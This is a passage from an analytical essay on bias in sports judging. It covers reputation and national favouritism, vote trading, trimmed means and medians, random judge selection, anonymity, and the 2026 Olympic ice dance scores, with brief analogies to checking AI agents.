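If the gymnast in the example made a fault worth a full point, the routine would deserve an 8.0 instead of the expected 9.0. The judge with the good view would deduct only half a point and give 8.5, and the judge with the poor view would deduct 0.2 and give 8.8.

Reputation bias gets worse when the judge has to decide whether a fault happened at all. Suppose champion snowboarders miss 1 grab in 100 and newcomers miss 1 in 5. To the judge, 80% of missed grabs look doubtful, but so do 5% of clean ones.

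| In 2,000 runs by each group | Champions | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Missed grabs | 20 | 400 |
| Missed grabs that look doubtful | 16 | 320 |
| Clean grabs that look doubtful | 99 | 80 |
| Chance that a doubtful grab was missed | 14% | 80% |

A judge who deducts points whenever a miss is more likely than not will penalise every doubtful grab by a newcomer and none by a champion. That judge is right about 99% of the champions' runs but catches none of their 20 misses. Someone who checked an AI agent with an excellent record in the same way would also be right about nearly every run, but would miss the rare failures that the check may be meant to find.

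A low chance of a fault is a good reason not to deduct points yet, but not a good reason to stop looking. If the judges watched a clear replay of all 115 doubtful grabs by champions, they would find 16 of the 20 misses. The other four would still look clean, as Parrot's did in Beijing.

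## Do judges favour athletes from their own country?

Judges usually favour athletes from their own country. This bias is easier to detect than the effects of seating or reputation because it tends to affect only one judge's score, so comparing the judges' scores for the same performance reveals it.

*National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviews 68 works on the subject. Of these, 34 tested whether judges give inflated marks to compatriots, and 28 of those found at least some sign that they do. Many of these studies are weak, and half did not account for judges who are generous to everybody. But the 12 with the best controls, which covered figure skating, ski jumping, diving, dressage and several kinds of gymnastics, all found the bias.

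### The size of the bias

A tenth of a point matters much more in gymnastics than in halfpipe, so researchers usually measure a judge's bias in within-performance standard deviations. This unit is how far judges' marks for the same performance typically lie from the panel's average. In skating data from 2000 to 2002, Zitzewitz found that judges placed skaters from their own country 0.45 standard deviations higher than the other judges did.

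That is a moderate bias. If ordinary disagreement follows a bell curve, a fair judge will mark an athlete above the panel's average half the time, and a judge with this bias will do so for about 67% of compatriots. Each judge gave two marks out of 6 at the time, and 0.45 units comes to about 0.16 points on the two combined. A single mark can't show that a judge is biased, but Zitzewitz notes that 20 to 25 performances can be enough to detect the bias statistically.

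For gymnastics, Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, analysed execution and artistry marks from 21 competitions. Their unit is similar: the typical error of an average judge at each level of performance, measured from the panel's median. These are their estimates of the average bias towards compatriots, with an asterisk where the figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero:

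| Discipline | All gymnasts | Top eight finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Women's artistic | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Rhythmic | 0.34 | 0.30* |
| Aerobic | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Acrobatic | 0.04* | 0.08* |
| Trampoline | −0.05* | 0.02* |

In Braeunig's review, national bias in skating, ski jumping and dressage ranges from 0.13 to 0.50 within-performance standard deviations. *Maximizing Diver Score by Examining Discrepancies in Diver Competency and Judges' Marks* (McGee, 2025) reports that researchers also found national favouritism in diving at the 2000 Olympics, but does not give its size.

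Even the largest gymnastics figure amounts to only 0.06 to 0.15 points out of 10 for the top men, depending on the apparatus, though the best gymnasts' scores are close enough for that to matter. When Heiniger and Mercier removed compatriot judges' marks from the all-around finals, in which gymnasts compete on every apparatus, the ranking changed somewhere in 42% of the finals, but only one podium changed. The 42% probably overstates the harm, since removing any judge's marks would sometimes change a ranking.

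Heiniger and Mercier found no significant sign that judges also help a compatriot by marking down rivals. However, they counted only the gymnasts ranked immediately above and below the compatriot as rivals, which may be too narrow. Rivals are obvious in surfing because surfers compete in small heats. Braeunig's review describes a surfing study in which judges marked down a compatriot's opponents when the compatriot was in danger of losing. That study didn't account for how strict each judge generally was, so it is suggestive at best.

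### A few bad judges, or most of them?

Judges differ widely in how much they favour athletes from their own country. In men's artistic gymnastics, Heiniger and Mercier estimate an average bias of 0.71 for South Korean judges and −0.12 for Dutch judges, so the Dutch were slightly hard on their own gymnasts. But both countries had good judges and bad ones, and part of the gap comes from one very generous South Korean judge and two unusually harsh Dutch ones.

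The worst judges had a national bias two to three times as large as an average judge's typical error. Heiniger and Mercier say that these judges should probably never judge gymnastics again. That seems too strong for some of them, because a judge may have marked only a handful of compatriots, and when researchers test many judges, a few fair ones will look biased by chance. Heiniger and Mercier recommend carefully reviewing the performances when a judge has given only one or two marks to compatriots, in case the median was wrong.

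Braeunig (2025), in *Patriotic bias in sports judging*, estimated the bias of each of the 46 figure skating judges in the data from the 2022 Olympics and found that many systematically gave compatriots higher marks. If gymnastics is similar, removing the most biased judges would help, but a good deal of favouritism would remain among the rest.

### What the rest of the panel does

The other judges can see when a skater has a compatriot on the panel, and this may affect their marks. In skating data from before the 2002 reforms, they gave skaters higher marks when a compatriot was on the panel. The compatriot effect is the total advantage an athlete gets from having a compatriot on the panel, including any contribution from the other judges. Zitzewitz estimates that the compatriot accounted for 25–30% of it and the other judges for 70–75%.

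The most biased judge, the compatriot, contributes the smaller share of the gain because the other judges are more numerous. If the compatriot on a panel of eight adds three units and each of the seven colleagues adds one, the colleagues contribute 70% of the ten-unit total. As with any collusion, a within-performance comparison understates the gain, here by four-fifths, because it measures only the two-unit difference between the compatriot and each colleague.

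One possible reason for the colleagues' generosity is vote trading, in which judges agree to favour each other's athletes. At the 2002 Olympics, five judges put a Russian pair first, allegedly by prior agreement, although the general consensus was that a Canadian pair had skated better. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, indicated that her federation had pressured her to back the Russians in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dance, but later retracted this.

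The marks show signs of similar alliances. Zitzewitz tried every way of sorting the ten leading skating countries into two blocs. The best fit put Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States in one bloc and France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine in the other, with China and Japan in neither. Apart from China, which allegedly voted with the Russians, these are the alliances that people suspected in the 2002 pairs event. The match is more convincing because Zitzewitz had left that event out of the data.

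However, judges can shift their marks in the same direction without making a deal. Braeunig's review mentions a reluctance to give outlying marks and a temporary sense of unity within a panel. A judge who expects a colleague to give a compatriot a high mark may raise their own mark slightly to avoid looking harsh.

A better test for trading uses judges who never mark the skater. In data from 2003 to 2009, Zitzewitz found that a compatriot on the skater's own panel raised the sum of the judges' marks by 0.390 points, while a compatriot judging another discipline at the same event raised it by 0.094. A trade between disciplines would explain the second figure, which ordinary favouritism and panel unity do not easily explain. The effect is small, so I would treat it as a reason for suspicion, not as proof.

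Braeunig is more sceptical about vote trading, concluding that it adds little because Zitzewitz's compatriot effect, 0.14 to 0.18 within-performance standard deviations, is at the low end of the estimates for a single judge's bias. But that range is the rise in the whole panel's average. A judge with a bias of 0.45 would raise the average of nine judges by only 0.05 if the others didn't change their scores. The effect is about three times as large, which suggests that the other judges did contribute, whether or not they had agreed to.

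### Do ski jumping judges cancel the bias?

In ski jumping, by contrast, judges seemed to compensate for one another's national bias. *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz, 2006) found that they gave lower marks to jumpers who had a compatriot on the panel, and attributed this to a preference for fairness.

When the other judges lower their marks to compensate for a compatriot's generosity, comparing the judges on one jump overstates the compatriot's bias. If the compatriot on a panel of five adds two units and the other four judges each take off half a unit, the plain average doesn't change and the jumper gains nothing. But the compatriot appears to be 2.5 units too generous, rather than two.

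Later evidence doesn't confirm the compensation. *Nationalistic bias among international experts* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2022) used data from all World Cup, World Championship and Olympic ski jumping competitions from the 2010/11 to 2016/17 seasons. Judges still gave their compatriots significantly higher marks, but there was no significant difference in other judges' marks for jumpers with a compatriot on the panel. According to Braeunig's review, the apparent response of other judges in ski jumping becomes much weaker once researchers allow for home advantage. The review also cites a study by Bouwens, Hofmann and Lechner in which other judges gave these jumpers higher marks, though the result was significant only without spectators.

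Perhaps judges compensated for a colleague's biased marks around 2000 and later stopped, or perhaps the original finding came partly from where the competitions took place. Either way, relying on other judges to cancel a biased mark would be unwise. The review reports that in dressage the other judges add to the advantage, as they do in skating.

In ski jumping, too, people can easily confuse national bias with the effects of a poor view. After Halvor Egner Granerud lost a world title by 0.5 points in December 2020, a Norwegian television studio discussed whether the judges could see the jumpers well enough from their tower. An article in Science Norway argues that the view may matter less than national bias, because all five judges watch from the same place. This reasoning applies to disagreements between the judges, but a poor view could still hurt one jumper more than another if it hides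 some faults and not others.

### Shared training, familiarity and taste

Judges may sincerely prefer their compatriots' performances. A skater and a judge from the same country have often come up through the same national system, and the judge may have advised skaters in training, so the two could easily develop the same idea of what good skating looks like. Someone who has spent a year checking one company's AI agents might start to mistake the agents' habits for good practice, though this is only an inference from sport.

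Familiarity could affect scores even without a shared style. People find a familiar performance easier to take in and tend to like it more, even if they don't remember seeing it before. This is similar to the memory effect Ste-Marie found in gymnastics judges, except that it would consistently help the home athletes.

Some of the ski jumping evidence fits these explanations. In *The Impact of Age on Nationality Bias and Cultural Proximity Bias*, Scholten, Schneemann and Deutscher found that judges also favoured jumpers from culturally similar countries. National bias was weaker among younger judges, perhaps because they grew up in a more international sport or because they worry more about their careers.

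Braeunig's Olympic study compares skating with snowboarding to test whether shared national training causes judges to favour compatriots. Skaters and their judges rise through local clubs and national federations, while snowboarders travel, train and exchange tricks internationally, so the bias would be stronger in skating if shared national training causes it. At the 2022 Olympics, skating judges gave compatriots an extra 0.27 points per element, on a scale from −5 to +5, and 0.11 per program component, on a scale up to 10. Snowboard judges gave compatriots an extra 0.36 points out of 100. Braeunig divided these figures by the overall spread of marks in each sport and got 0.12 for skating and 0.01 for snowboarding.

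This makes snowboarding look better than it should. Snowboarders who fall get very low marks, so the overall spread is about 28 points, and almost any bias looks tiny beside that. Judges' marks for the same run vary much less. Krumer and colleagues found an average gap of 2.40 points between freeski judges, which implies a within-performance standard deviation of about 2.1 if the marks follow a bell curve. If snowboard judges agree about as closely, their bias is 0.17 in the units used for the other sports, which is still fairly small but not negligible.

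Freeski is also hard for the theory to explain. It shares a federation and a judging handbook with snowboarding, yet its judges significantly favoured compatriots before the scoring rules changed in the 2018–19 season. Braeunig acknowledges that skating and snowboarding also differ in who appoints the judges and how complicated the marking is, so the comparison can't establish that national training is the cause.

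Shared taste probably contributes something to the mark a judge gives a compatriot, but it can't account for most of the athlete's advantage. An Italian judge who likes the Russian style should like it just as much when there is no Russian on the panel. Zitzewitz found that the other judges' marks changed depending on whether a skater had a compatriot on the panel, and these changes made up most of the compatriot effect in skating. The bias was also nearly as large in grades of execution as in the more artistic marks, even though grades of execution cover technical matters such as using the correct edge of the blade.

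### Can the marks reveal intent?

A judge can favour compatriots without giving a mark that seems dishonest, and perhaps without noticing. Braeunig's review describes an informal practice in which judges who hesitate between two marks give a compatriot the higher one, but choose at random for other athletes. If a judge hesitated every time, compatriots would gain an average of half a step on the marking scale over other athletes. Skating components are marked in steps of 0.25, so half a step is 0.125, close to the 0.11 that Braeunig found. The biases of 0.27 per skating element and 0.36 per snowboard run are also less than half of a one-point step. The average bias therefore doesn't require outrageous marks, though this doesn't prove that judges behave this way.

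Researchers often look for intent by checking whether bias increases when more is at stake. Heiniger and Mercier interpret their higher figures for finalists as evidence that judges "bend the rules further when it counts". But they measure bias in units of the judges' typical error, which shrinks as gymnasts get better because judges agree more closely about good routines. In men's gymnastics, the typical error is 0.24 points for a routine that deserves 8.0 and 0.15 points for one that deserves 9.0. A bias of 0.43 units on the first routine and a bias of 0.68 units on the second both come to 0.10 points. A judge who always gave compatriots an extra tenth of a point, the smallest possible step, would produce this pattern regardless of the stakes, although the extra tenth would do more damage in a final.

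Evidence from other sports on whether judges adjust their bias strategically is mixed. Of the 12 studies in Braeunig's review that considered this, eight found some sign of it, but often without a proper statistical test. Scholten and colleagues found no increase in bias at critical moments in ski jumping, which Braeunig takes as a sign that the bias there is unintentional. But it could equally come from judges who deliberately add the same amount to their compatriots' scores every time.

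The size of the bias also varies by country. In ski jumping, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski found a larger bias among judges from more corrupt countries, and Science Norway singles out French, Czech, Polish and especially Russian judges. Familiarity alone wouldn't predict these differences, since judges everywhere know their own country's athletes. But the review reports no such link with corruption in gymnastics, and a national average can't show what an individual judge intended.

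The clearest evidence that bias is intentional comes from what people have said rather than from marks. In 1998, another judge taped the Ukrainian judge Yuri Balkov saying how he planned to rank the competitors. The former skating champion Katarina Witt said of judges under state control, "They were told to. They had no choice."

Zitzewitz points out that a judge who gives a compatriot higher marks may be cancelling an unfair bias against the skater instead of creating one in the skater's favour. A federation would need a reliable control score to tell the difference, because the marks alone can't show which judges were right.

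## What does dropping the highest and lowest marks achieve?

A federation that can't tell which judge is biased can still limit how much any one judge matters. The usual method is the trimmed mean. With the marks of $n$ judges in order from the lowest, $x_{(1)}$, to the highest, $x_{(n)}$, dropping one at each end gives

$$T = \frac{x_{(2)} + x_{(3)} + \dots + x_{(n-1)}}{n-2}$$

Krumer and colleagues point out that a trimmed mean was also used outside sport to set LIBOR, once the key benchmark for lending between banks. They add that an international body of securities regulators recommended the method because it gives individuals less reason to manipulate the result.

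### One element, nine judges

In the team event at the Milan Olympics, Diana Davis and Gleb Smolkin of Georgia performed a combination of two lifts. On the ISU marks sheet, five judges gave it a 3 and four gave it a 4. Dropping the highest and lowest marks, one 4 and one 3, leaves an average of 3.43.

Suppose one of the judges who gave a 3 had given a 5 instead. The 5 is dropped, along with one of the 3s, but the average of the remaining marks still rises by 0.14, to 3.57, because the judge's honest 3 is missing and a 4 that would have been dropped now counts. The plain average would have risen by 0.22, from 3.44 to 3.67, so trimming reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

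When the highest and lowest marks are dropped, a judge can still raise a score by inflating a mark, but going above the highest mark from any other judge adds nothing more. The most a judge can gain is a seventh of the gap between that mark and their own honest mark. A 4 would therefore have helped Davis and Smolkin as much as the 5 did, and a judge who thought the lifts deserved a 4 would have gained nothing by giving a 5.

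It also works much less well against two judges than against one:

| | Honest marks | One judge turns a 3 into a 5 | Two judges do so | All nine add 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 3.44 | 3.67 | 3.89 | 4.44 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.43 | 3.57 | 3.86 | 4.43 |
| Median | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When two of the nine judges exaggerate, the trimmed mean rises by 0.43 and the plain mean by 0.44, so trimming removes almost none of the exaggeration. Trimming also can't correct an error that all the judges share, as with the missed grab in Beijing. If all nine judges score a point too high, the trimmed mean rises by the full point.

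### The median and majority ranking

The median is the most extreme form of trimming. With nine judges, it drops the four highest and four lowest marks and keeps the middle one. In the table, a single judge moves the median by a whole grade, despite its reputation for resisting outliers, because the panel was split almost evenly and the grades are whole numbers. If six judges had given a 3 and three had given a 4, no single judge could have moved it.

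In theory, the median also encourages honesty. Krumer and colleagues cite a 1980 proof by Moulin that applies to voters who each want the result to be as close as possible to their own opinion. Raising the mark changes nothing if such a judge's opinion is already above the median, and can only push the result further from what the judge wants if it is below. In a laboratory experiment by Puppe and Rollmann, people divided a budget between public projects, and more of them voted honestly under the median than under the mean.

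However, the proof doesn't cover a judge who wants a compatriot's score to be as high as possible. When the final score is the median, an inflated mark from that judge never lowers the compatriot's score and sometimes raises it.

Until 2002, figure skating used scoring methods similar to the median, in which a majority of the judges decided the result. Each judge's marks were used only to rank the skaters, and a skater's overall place depended on the median of those ranks. Zitzewitz explains that a skater ranked first by five of nine judges would win even if the other four ranked them last. In 1998 the ISU switched to comparing skaters in pairs, so a skater whom more judges preferred could finish ahead of one with a better median rank.

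Majority ranking protects well against a minority of biased judges, but it may encourage a majority to collude. Suppose five judges agree to put skater A ahead of skater B by 0.1 points each, while the other four honestly think B was better by 0.3 points. Under majority ranking, A wins by five votes to four. Under a trimmed mean of these margins, B wins by 0.07 points, because the honest judges' stronger opinions count. To win under the trimmed mean, the five would have to favor A by more, which people would be more likely to notice.

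This is probably part of why Zitzewitz argued that ski jumping and, especially, figure skating trim extreme marks too aggressively. He concluded that heavy trimming discards information and may make vote trading easier. Under majority ranking, someone trading for votes needs only five judges to agree, and none of them has to give a mark that looks strange.

If judges' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the median of nine marks is only about as precise as the plain average of six, a loss equivalent to removing three judges. Dropping the highest and lowest marks and averaging the rest loses the equivalent of only about half a judge. This modern skating rule therefore seems a reasonable compromise for handling ordinary mistakes, although it protects less well than the median against one partisan judge and does little against two or more.

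### Did trimming make freeski judges fairer?

Trimming might also change the marks that judges give. The official results show which marks were crossed out, so a judge who wants to look impartial has a reason to avoid extreme marks. But a judge who wants to help a compatriot still has a reason to give the highest mark, because it is dropped in place of another judge's high mark, which then stays in the average. We can't tell from theory which motive is stronger.

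Krumer and colleagues tested this with the 29,383 freeski halfpipe marks described earlier. Until the 2018–19 season, a skier's score was the plain average of five judges' marks. From that season on, the federation used six judges, or occasionally seven, and dropped the highest and lowest marks. The marks come from World Cups, world championships and Olympics held before and after the change.

Before trimming, judges gave their compatriots 0.365 points more than the other judges gave for the same run. With trimming, the difference was 0.125 points, about a third as large and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Krumer and colleagues conclude that trimming was the main reason for the drop.

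That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A bias that is significant in one period and not in the next hasn't necessarily changed, because the second estimate may be too imprecise to detect it. The right test is whether the change itself differs from zero. The change was −0.240 with a standard error of 0.168, which gives a 95% range of roughly −0.57 to +0.09, so the data are consistent with the bias disappearing completely or increasing slightly. Krumer and colleagues report that the overall change isn't significant, but they leave this out of their abstract.

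The results for different stages of competition don't form a clear pattern either:

| | Bias before (points) | Bias after | Change (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All competitions | 0.365 | 0.125 | −0.240 (0.168) |
| Men's qualification | 0.214 | 0.136 | −0.078 (0.178) |
| Men's finals | 0.635 | 0.105 | −0.530 (0.220) |
| Women's qualification | 0.387 | −0.016 | −0.403 (0.247) |
| Women's finals | 0.477 | 0.468 | −0.009 (0.495) |

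The bias almost vanished in men's finals but barely changed in women's finals. In qualification, it fell more for women than for men. Krumer and colleagues suggest that judging may be more subjective in women's finals, where stakes are also high. But the standard error for women's finals is so large that the true change could be a drop or a rise of nearly a whole point, so there may be nothing to explain. Only one of their eleven comparisons, the drop in men's finals, reaches the usual 5% threshold, which is weak evidence given the number of comparisons.

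A simpler count supports their case better. Before the change, judges gave a compatriot the highest mark on the panel about 28% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from an unbiased judge on a panel of five. Afterwards the figure was 19.4% for men and 21.2% for women, compared with the 16.7% expected without bias. The excess shrank for both, though it was still significant for the women.

Suppose the bias did fall. Other things changed too:

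- **The panels grew.** Krumer and colleagues show that adding a sixth judge could shrink the measured bias by at most 20% if the existing judges kept marking as before. This answers the arithmetical worry, but not the behavioural one. As Zitzewitz argues about skating, a larger panel gives each judge less influence and more colleagues to be compared with, and both are reasons to be less biased.
- **The judges were mostly different people.** There were 29 judges before the change and 38 after it, but only 55 altogether, so just 12 judged in both periods. The statistical model allows for judges who are generous to everyone. It doesn't allow for the possibility that the newer judges were less partial to their own countries.
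- **An automatic alert arrived.** From about the 2019–20 season, software warned the head judge when marks for a run were unusually far apart. Judges' marks didn't become more similar in general, which counts against a large effect, but a judge tempted to favour a compatriot may still have been more careful.

Snowboard halfpipe could have helped distinguish these explanations, because it is under the same federation and has always used trimming. If snowboard judges' bias fell at the same time, trimming can't be the reason. The study doesn't include this comparison.

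*Outlier aversion in subjective evaluation* (2007), a study of world figure skating championships from 2001 to 2003, found that judges adjusted their scores to reach a certain level of agreement with the rest of the panel. If freeski judges do the same, the gap could have shrunk partly because a compatriot judge's colleagues raised their marks, rather than because the compatriot lowered theirs. That would make the panel look fairer but its score less accurate. Comparing marks for the same run can't distinguish between these two explanations.

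Freeski judges probably became less biased, but it's hard to say how much of this was due to trimming. The bias had little practical effect. On a panel of five, a bias of 0.365 points from one judge raises the plain average by about 0.07 points out of 100.

### How a tilt survived in the 2026 Olympic ice dance

At the Olympics in Milan on 11 February 2026, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France won the ice dance with 225.82 points, and Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States came second with 224.39. According to the ISU's marks sheets, the French couple gained 0.46 of their 1.43-point margin in the rhythm dance and the other 0.97 in the free dance.

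The French judge, Jezabel Dabouis, favoured the French couple by nearly eight points in the free dance, as Reuters reported in *Olympics-Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash* (2026). The sheet identifies judges only by number, but just one column fits that description. Converting each judge's grades into points and adding the components gives these margins:

| Judge | Preferred couple | Margin in points |
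|---|---|---|
| 1 | France | 7.7 |
| 3 | France | 4.3 |
| 9 | France | 3.2 |
| 6 | France | 1.0 |
| 4 | United States | 0.02 |
| 2 | United States | 0.7 |
| 7 | United States | 1.3 |
| 8 | United States | 3.7 |
| 5 | United States | 4.1 |

The two couples' elements had the same total base value, 46.79, and neither couple had a deduction. The result of the free dance therefore depended entirely on the judges' opinions of quality.

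Five of the nine judges preferred the Americans, as the Associated Press also reported in *US duo winds up with silver medals* (2026). The agency said the other three judges who preferred the French did so by a slim margin, but of those three, only Judge 6 had a slim margin.

The winner of this free dance depends on the formula. A majority vote would have given it to the Americans, with the deciding fifth vote resting on a margin of 0.02 points. A plain average of all nine judges' marks would have put the French ahead by 0.71 points. The official method, which was meant to reduce the influence of extreme marks, put them ahead by 0.97.

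Part of the reason is the twizzles, a series of fast travelling turns on one foot, where the Associated Press noted a glaring mistake by Cizeron. Eight judges gave the French twizzles between 2 and 4, and Judge 4 gave them a 0. The trimmed mean dropped the 0, which raised the French score by about 0.11 points compared with a plain average. The formula would drop that 0 whether Judge 4 was too harsh or the others were too kind.

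Trimming left most of Judge 1's marks in the average. The ISU drops the highest and lowest marks separately for each element and each component, so a judge who slightly favours one couple on everything may never give the lone highest or lowest mark. Judge 1 gave 24 marks to the two couples, and only one of them, for the Americans' presentation, was the lone highest or lowest on the panel. For each of the other 23, another judge's mark was at least as extreme. For example, Judges 1 and 6 both gave the French couple a perfect 10 for composition, so dropping one 10 left the other in the average.

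A small bias in one judge's marks can produce a large margin. If a judge raises every grade for one couple's free dance by 1 and every component by a quarter of a point, that judge's total rises by about 8.5 points. If none of these marks are dropped, the panel's score rises by a seventh of that, or 1.2 points, which is most of the winning margin in Milan. A judge who also lowered the rival's marks in the same way would double the effect on the margin.

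Recalculating the free dance without Judge 1, with the usual trimming of the other eight judges, puts the Americans ahead by about 0.1 points. This judge therefore moved the result by about 1.05 points. That is close to 1.1, a seventh of the judge's 7.7-point margin, which would have been the effect if trimming had removed none of the judge's marks. With plain averages, removing the same judge would have moved the result by about 0.9. A biased mark that escapes trimming counts for more than it would in a plain average, because it makes up a seventh of the average instead of a ninth.

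Newsday (2026) carried the claim that Chock and Bates would have won if the French judge's score hadn't counted. Removing Judge 1 from the free dance alone would still leave the French couple ahead by about 0.4 points, because of their lead from the rhythm dance. But Newsday adds that Dabouis had a wide margin in the rhythm dance too, and one judge on that dance's score sheet favoured the French by about 5.7 points, far more than any other judge. If that judge was Dabouis, removing her marks from both dances would give the Americans the gold medal by about half a point.

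That test is not neutral, though, because it removes a judge from only one side. If Judge 5, who favoured the Americans most, is left out as well as Judge 1, the plain average of the other seven margins still puts the French couple ahead in the free dance by 0.4 points. The result was close enough that several reasonable methods give different winners.

One event also can't show why Judge 1 marked this way. Most of the margin came from low marks for the Americans, whose total from Judge 1 was 4.9 points below the panel's. Judge 1's total for the French was 1.8 points above the official score, and Judge 9's was higher still. A check for national bias that covered only the marks judges give their compatriots would have missed most of the margin.

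The ISU defended the result, saying it had "full confidence in the scores given" and that a range of marks on a panel is normal. It also cited the trimming of marks for each element and the technical panel's review.

The ISU is right about the range, since four judges besides Judge 1 had margins of more than three points, two in each direction. But the rest of its defence doesn't address the complaint. The technical panel doesn't mark quality, which was the only thing separating the couples in the free dance, and dropping the highest and lowest marks removed very little of the skew people complained about.

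Dropping the highest and lowest judges' totals for each couple, instead of trimming each mark separately, would have removed more of Judge 1's influence. Judge 1's total for the Americans was the lowest on the panel and would have been dropped. Judge 1's total for the French was the second highest, so it would still have counted. The French would still have won the free dance, by about 0.6 points.

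### Leaving out judges at random

After the 2002 scandal, the ISU also tried to limit the influence of individual judges by having a computer leave some of them out at random before calculating the trimmed mean. For example, it kept nine judges from a panel of twelve. According to Zitzewitz, the ISU argued that more judges would then have to collude to be certain of affecting a result.

The argument is correct, though limited. To be sure of holding at least five of the nine places that count, a bloc needs eight of the twelve judges, because the computer might randomly leave out three of its members. Without random selection, seven of the twelve would be a majority.

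But cheating can be worthwhile without a guaranteed majority. A bloc of seven would still get its majority in 84% of draws, and a bloc of six, which has no majority on the full panel, would get one in half of them. Random selection also doesn't reduce ordinary national bias on average, since each judge is equally likely to be included.

Randomly selecting which judges count also makes honest results depend partly on chance. The Yale statistician John Emerson examined the women's short program at the 2006 European championships. Only 50 of the 220 possible nine-judge panels drawn from the twelve judges would have produced the same ranking of the skaters, according to Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance*. Irina Slutskaya would have led under all 220. Behind her, Elena Sokolova had 60.88 points and Sarah Meier 60.87, and more than half of the possible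 panels would have placed Meier lower than she finished. Elena Gedevanishvili finished fourth, but more than half would have placed her second or third.

Chance also affected medals. At the 2006 world championships, the silver and bronze medallists in pairs would have swapped places if the ISU had counted every judge's marks.

Zitzewitz (2014), in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, describes an average of nine marks out of twelve as essentially the average of all twelve plus a random number. The size of that number is easy to work out for plain averages. Its standard deviation is the standard deviation of the judges' marks multiplied by

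$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{9} - \frac{1}{12}} = \frac{1}{6}$$

In the Milan free dance, the nine judges' margins between the French and American couples had a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. If twelve judges had disagreed as much and a computer had left out three at random, that draw alone would typically have shifted the margin by about 0.6 points. The official margin was 0.97, so the draw could easily have changed who won the free dance.

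Critics also worried that the software's designers could manipulate the selection, and the American skating federation refused to use it at its national competitions. Emerson proposed counting all twelve judges instead. This seems clearly better, because a larger panel reduces the effect of any one judge's bias and averages out more of the noise, while leaving judges out at random adds noise without changing the average bias.

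## Which rules for choosing, naming and checking judges reduce bias?

When the ISU began leaving out judges at random in the 2002–03 season, it also stopped showing outsiders which judge had given each mark, though the score sheets still listed the marks.

The argument for anonymity is that it makes deals between judges hard to enforce. Suppose Judge A promises to support a pair from Judge B's country in return for a favour in ice dance. If the marks carry names, B can check whether A kept the promise. Without names, A can agree to the deal, mark honestly and let B suspect someone else. Since B knows this, the deal is hardly worth offering. A judge under pressure from a national federation can also mark honestly without being identified. Zitzewitz compares the argument to the one for secret ballots, which protect voters from outside influence.

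But unlike voters, who may choose whomever they like, judges are supposed to be fair, and outsiders can't check whether a judge is fair without knowing which marks that judge gave. The ISU promised to monitor judges extensively itself, but a single internal monitor has no competitors and may have reasons to keep quiet. Zitzewitz points out that when anyone can study the marks, outside analysts compete and can correct one another.

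The ISU also removed judges' names from some score sheets for earlier events. This couldn't disrupt deals that judges had already carried out, so it seems to have protected only the sport's image.

### What happened when the names disappeared

The ISU hid the names about a year before it began replacing the old marks out of 6 with the current scoring system. Zitzewitz could therefore look at the two changes separately:

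| | Before the 2002 scandal | Anonymous, old scoring | Anonymous, new scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasons | 2000–02 | 2002–04 | 2003–09 |
| Events | 16 | 23 | 107 |
| Performances | 2,976 | 3,678 | 15,159 |
| Average number of judges | 8.4 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| Skaters with a compatriot on the panel | 53% | 69% | 68% |

The compatriot effect was about 20% larger under anonymity with the old scoring than before the scandal. The increase was not statistically significant, but the larger panels should have made the effect smaller, both because more scores were averaged and because each judge had less reason to cheat. If a compatriot adds three units and each colleague adds one, the average rises by 1.25 units on a panel of eight and by 1.18 on a panel of eleven, which is about 5% less. If only the compatriot were biased, the effect would be 27% smaller on the larger panel.

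The case for anonymity depends on bias falling, and there is no sign that it did. This doesn't prove that anonymity made judges more biased. The true change could have been zero or even a decrease, and no similar group of events kept the names and changed nothing else.

Skaters' home advantage also rose sharply after judges became anonymous. Judges may have become more generous to the hosts, or skaters may have performed better at home in those seasons. If judges caused the rise, their anonymity made it impossible to tell whether the generous ones came from the host country.

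According to Sportcal, the ISU decided to count every judge's marks at Junior Grand Prix events and print the judges' names beside them, so that its council could compare this procedure with the one used elsewhere. Zitzewitz found a smaller compatriot effect at junior events under the new scoring, as one would expect if publishing names discourages favouritism. But federations probably care less about junior results, and the two procedures differed in random selection as well as anonymity.

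### Why the ISU brought the names back

In 2014 the United States, Greece and Russia proposed ending judges' anonymity in skating. *ISU upholds election changes* (Around the Rings, 2021) reports that the proposal failed even though most members voted for it. The skating journalist Smith gives the vote as 30 to 24 with two abstentions, short of the required two-thirds. South Korea voted to keep anonymity, although it had presented a petition with two million signatures against the result of the women's event at that year's Olympics.

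The ISU voted to end anonymous judging in June 2016. Sports Illustrated's *Jan Dijkema elected president of International Skating Union* (2016) says members wanted more transparency. Ottavio Cinquanta, the outgoing president, opposed the change because he feared that collusion would return.

In the ice dance final in Milan, publishing the judges' names let the public see that a judge who preferred the French couple by nearly eight points was also French. Anonymous marks would have shown the preference but not the judge's nationality. Reuters reported that almost 17,000 people had signed a petition for an investigation within two days, but the ISU stood by the marks. Publishing the names helped people ask whether nationality had influenced the marks, but it didn't oblige anyone to answer.

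Publishing judges' names and marks does not eliminate favouritism either. Krumer and colleagues note that each freeski judge's name and marks were public throughout their study, including the seasons in which judges significantly favoured compatriots. Skating judges did so too at the 2022 Olympics, six years after the sport made their names public again.

*Judging the Judges* cites research by Price and Wolfers, who found that NBA officials were biased against players of another race. The bias later disappeared, probably because the original study had made it public. Publicity may work best on people who don't know they are biased. A judge who favours compatriots because a federation demands it already knows about the bias, and needs to expect some consequence for it.

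Zitzewitz suggests going further than the pre-2002 rules by publishing all the marks as a single dataset. Collecting them from web pages and PDF files took a lot of time. Easier access would help outside analysts much more than conspirators, because looking for a pattern requires hundreds of score sheets, while checking whether a judge kept a promise requires only one.

### Separating what happened from how good it was

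The new scoring system also introduced the technical panel, which took over from the judges the job of deciding what a skater had done.

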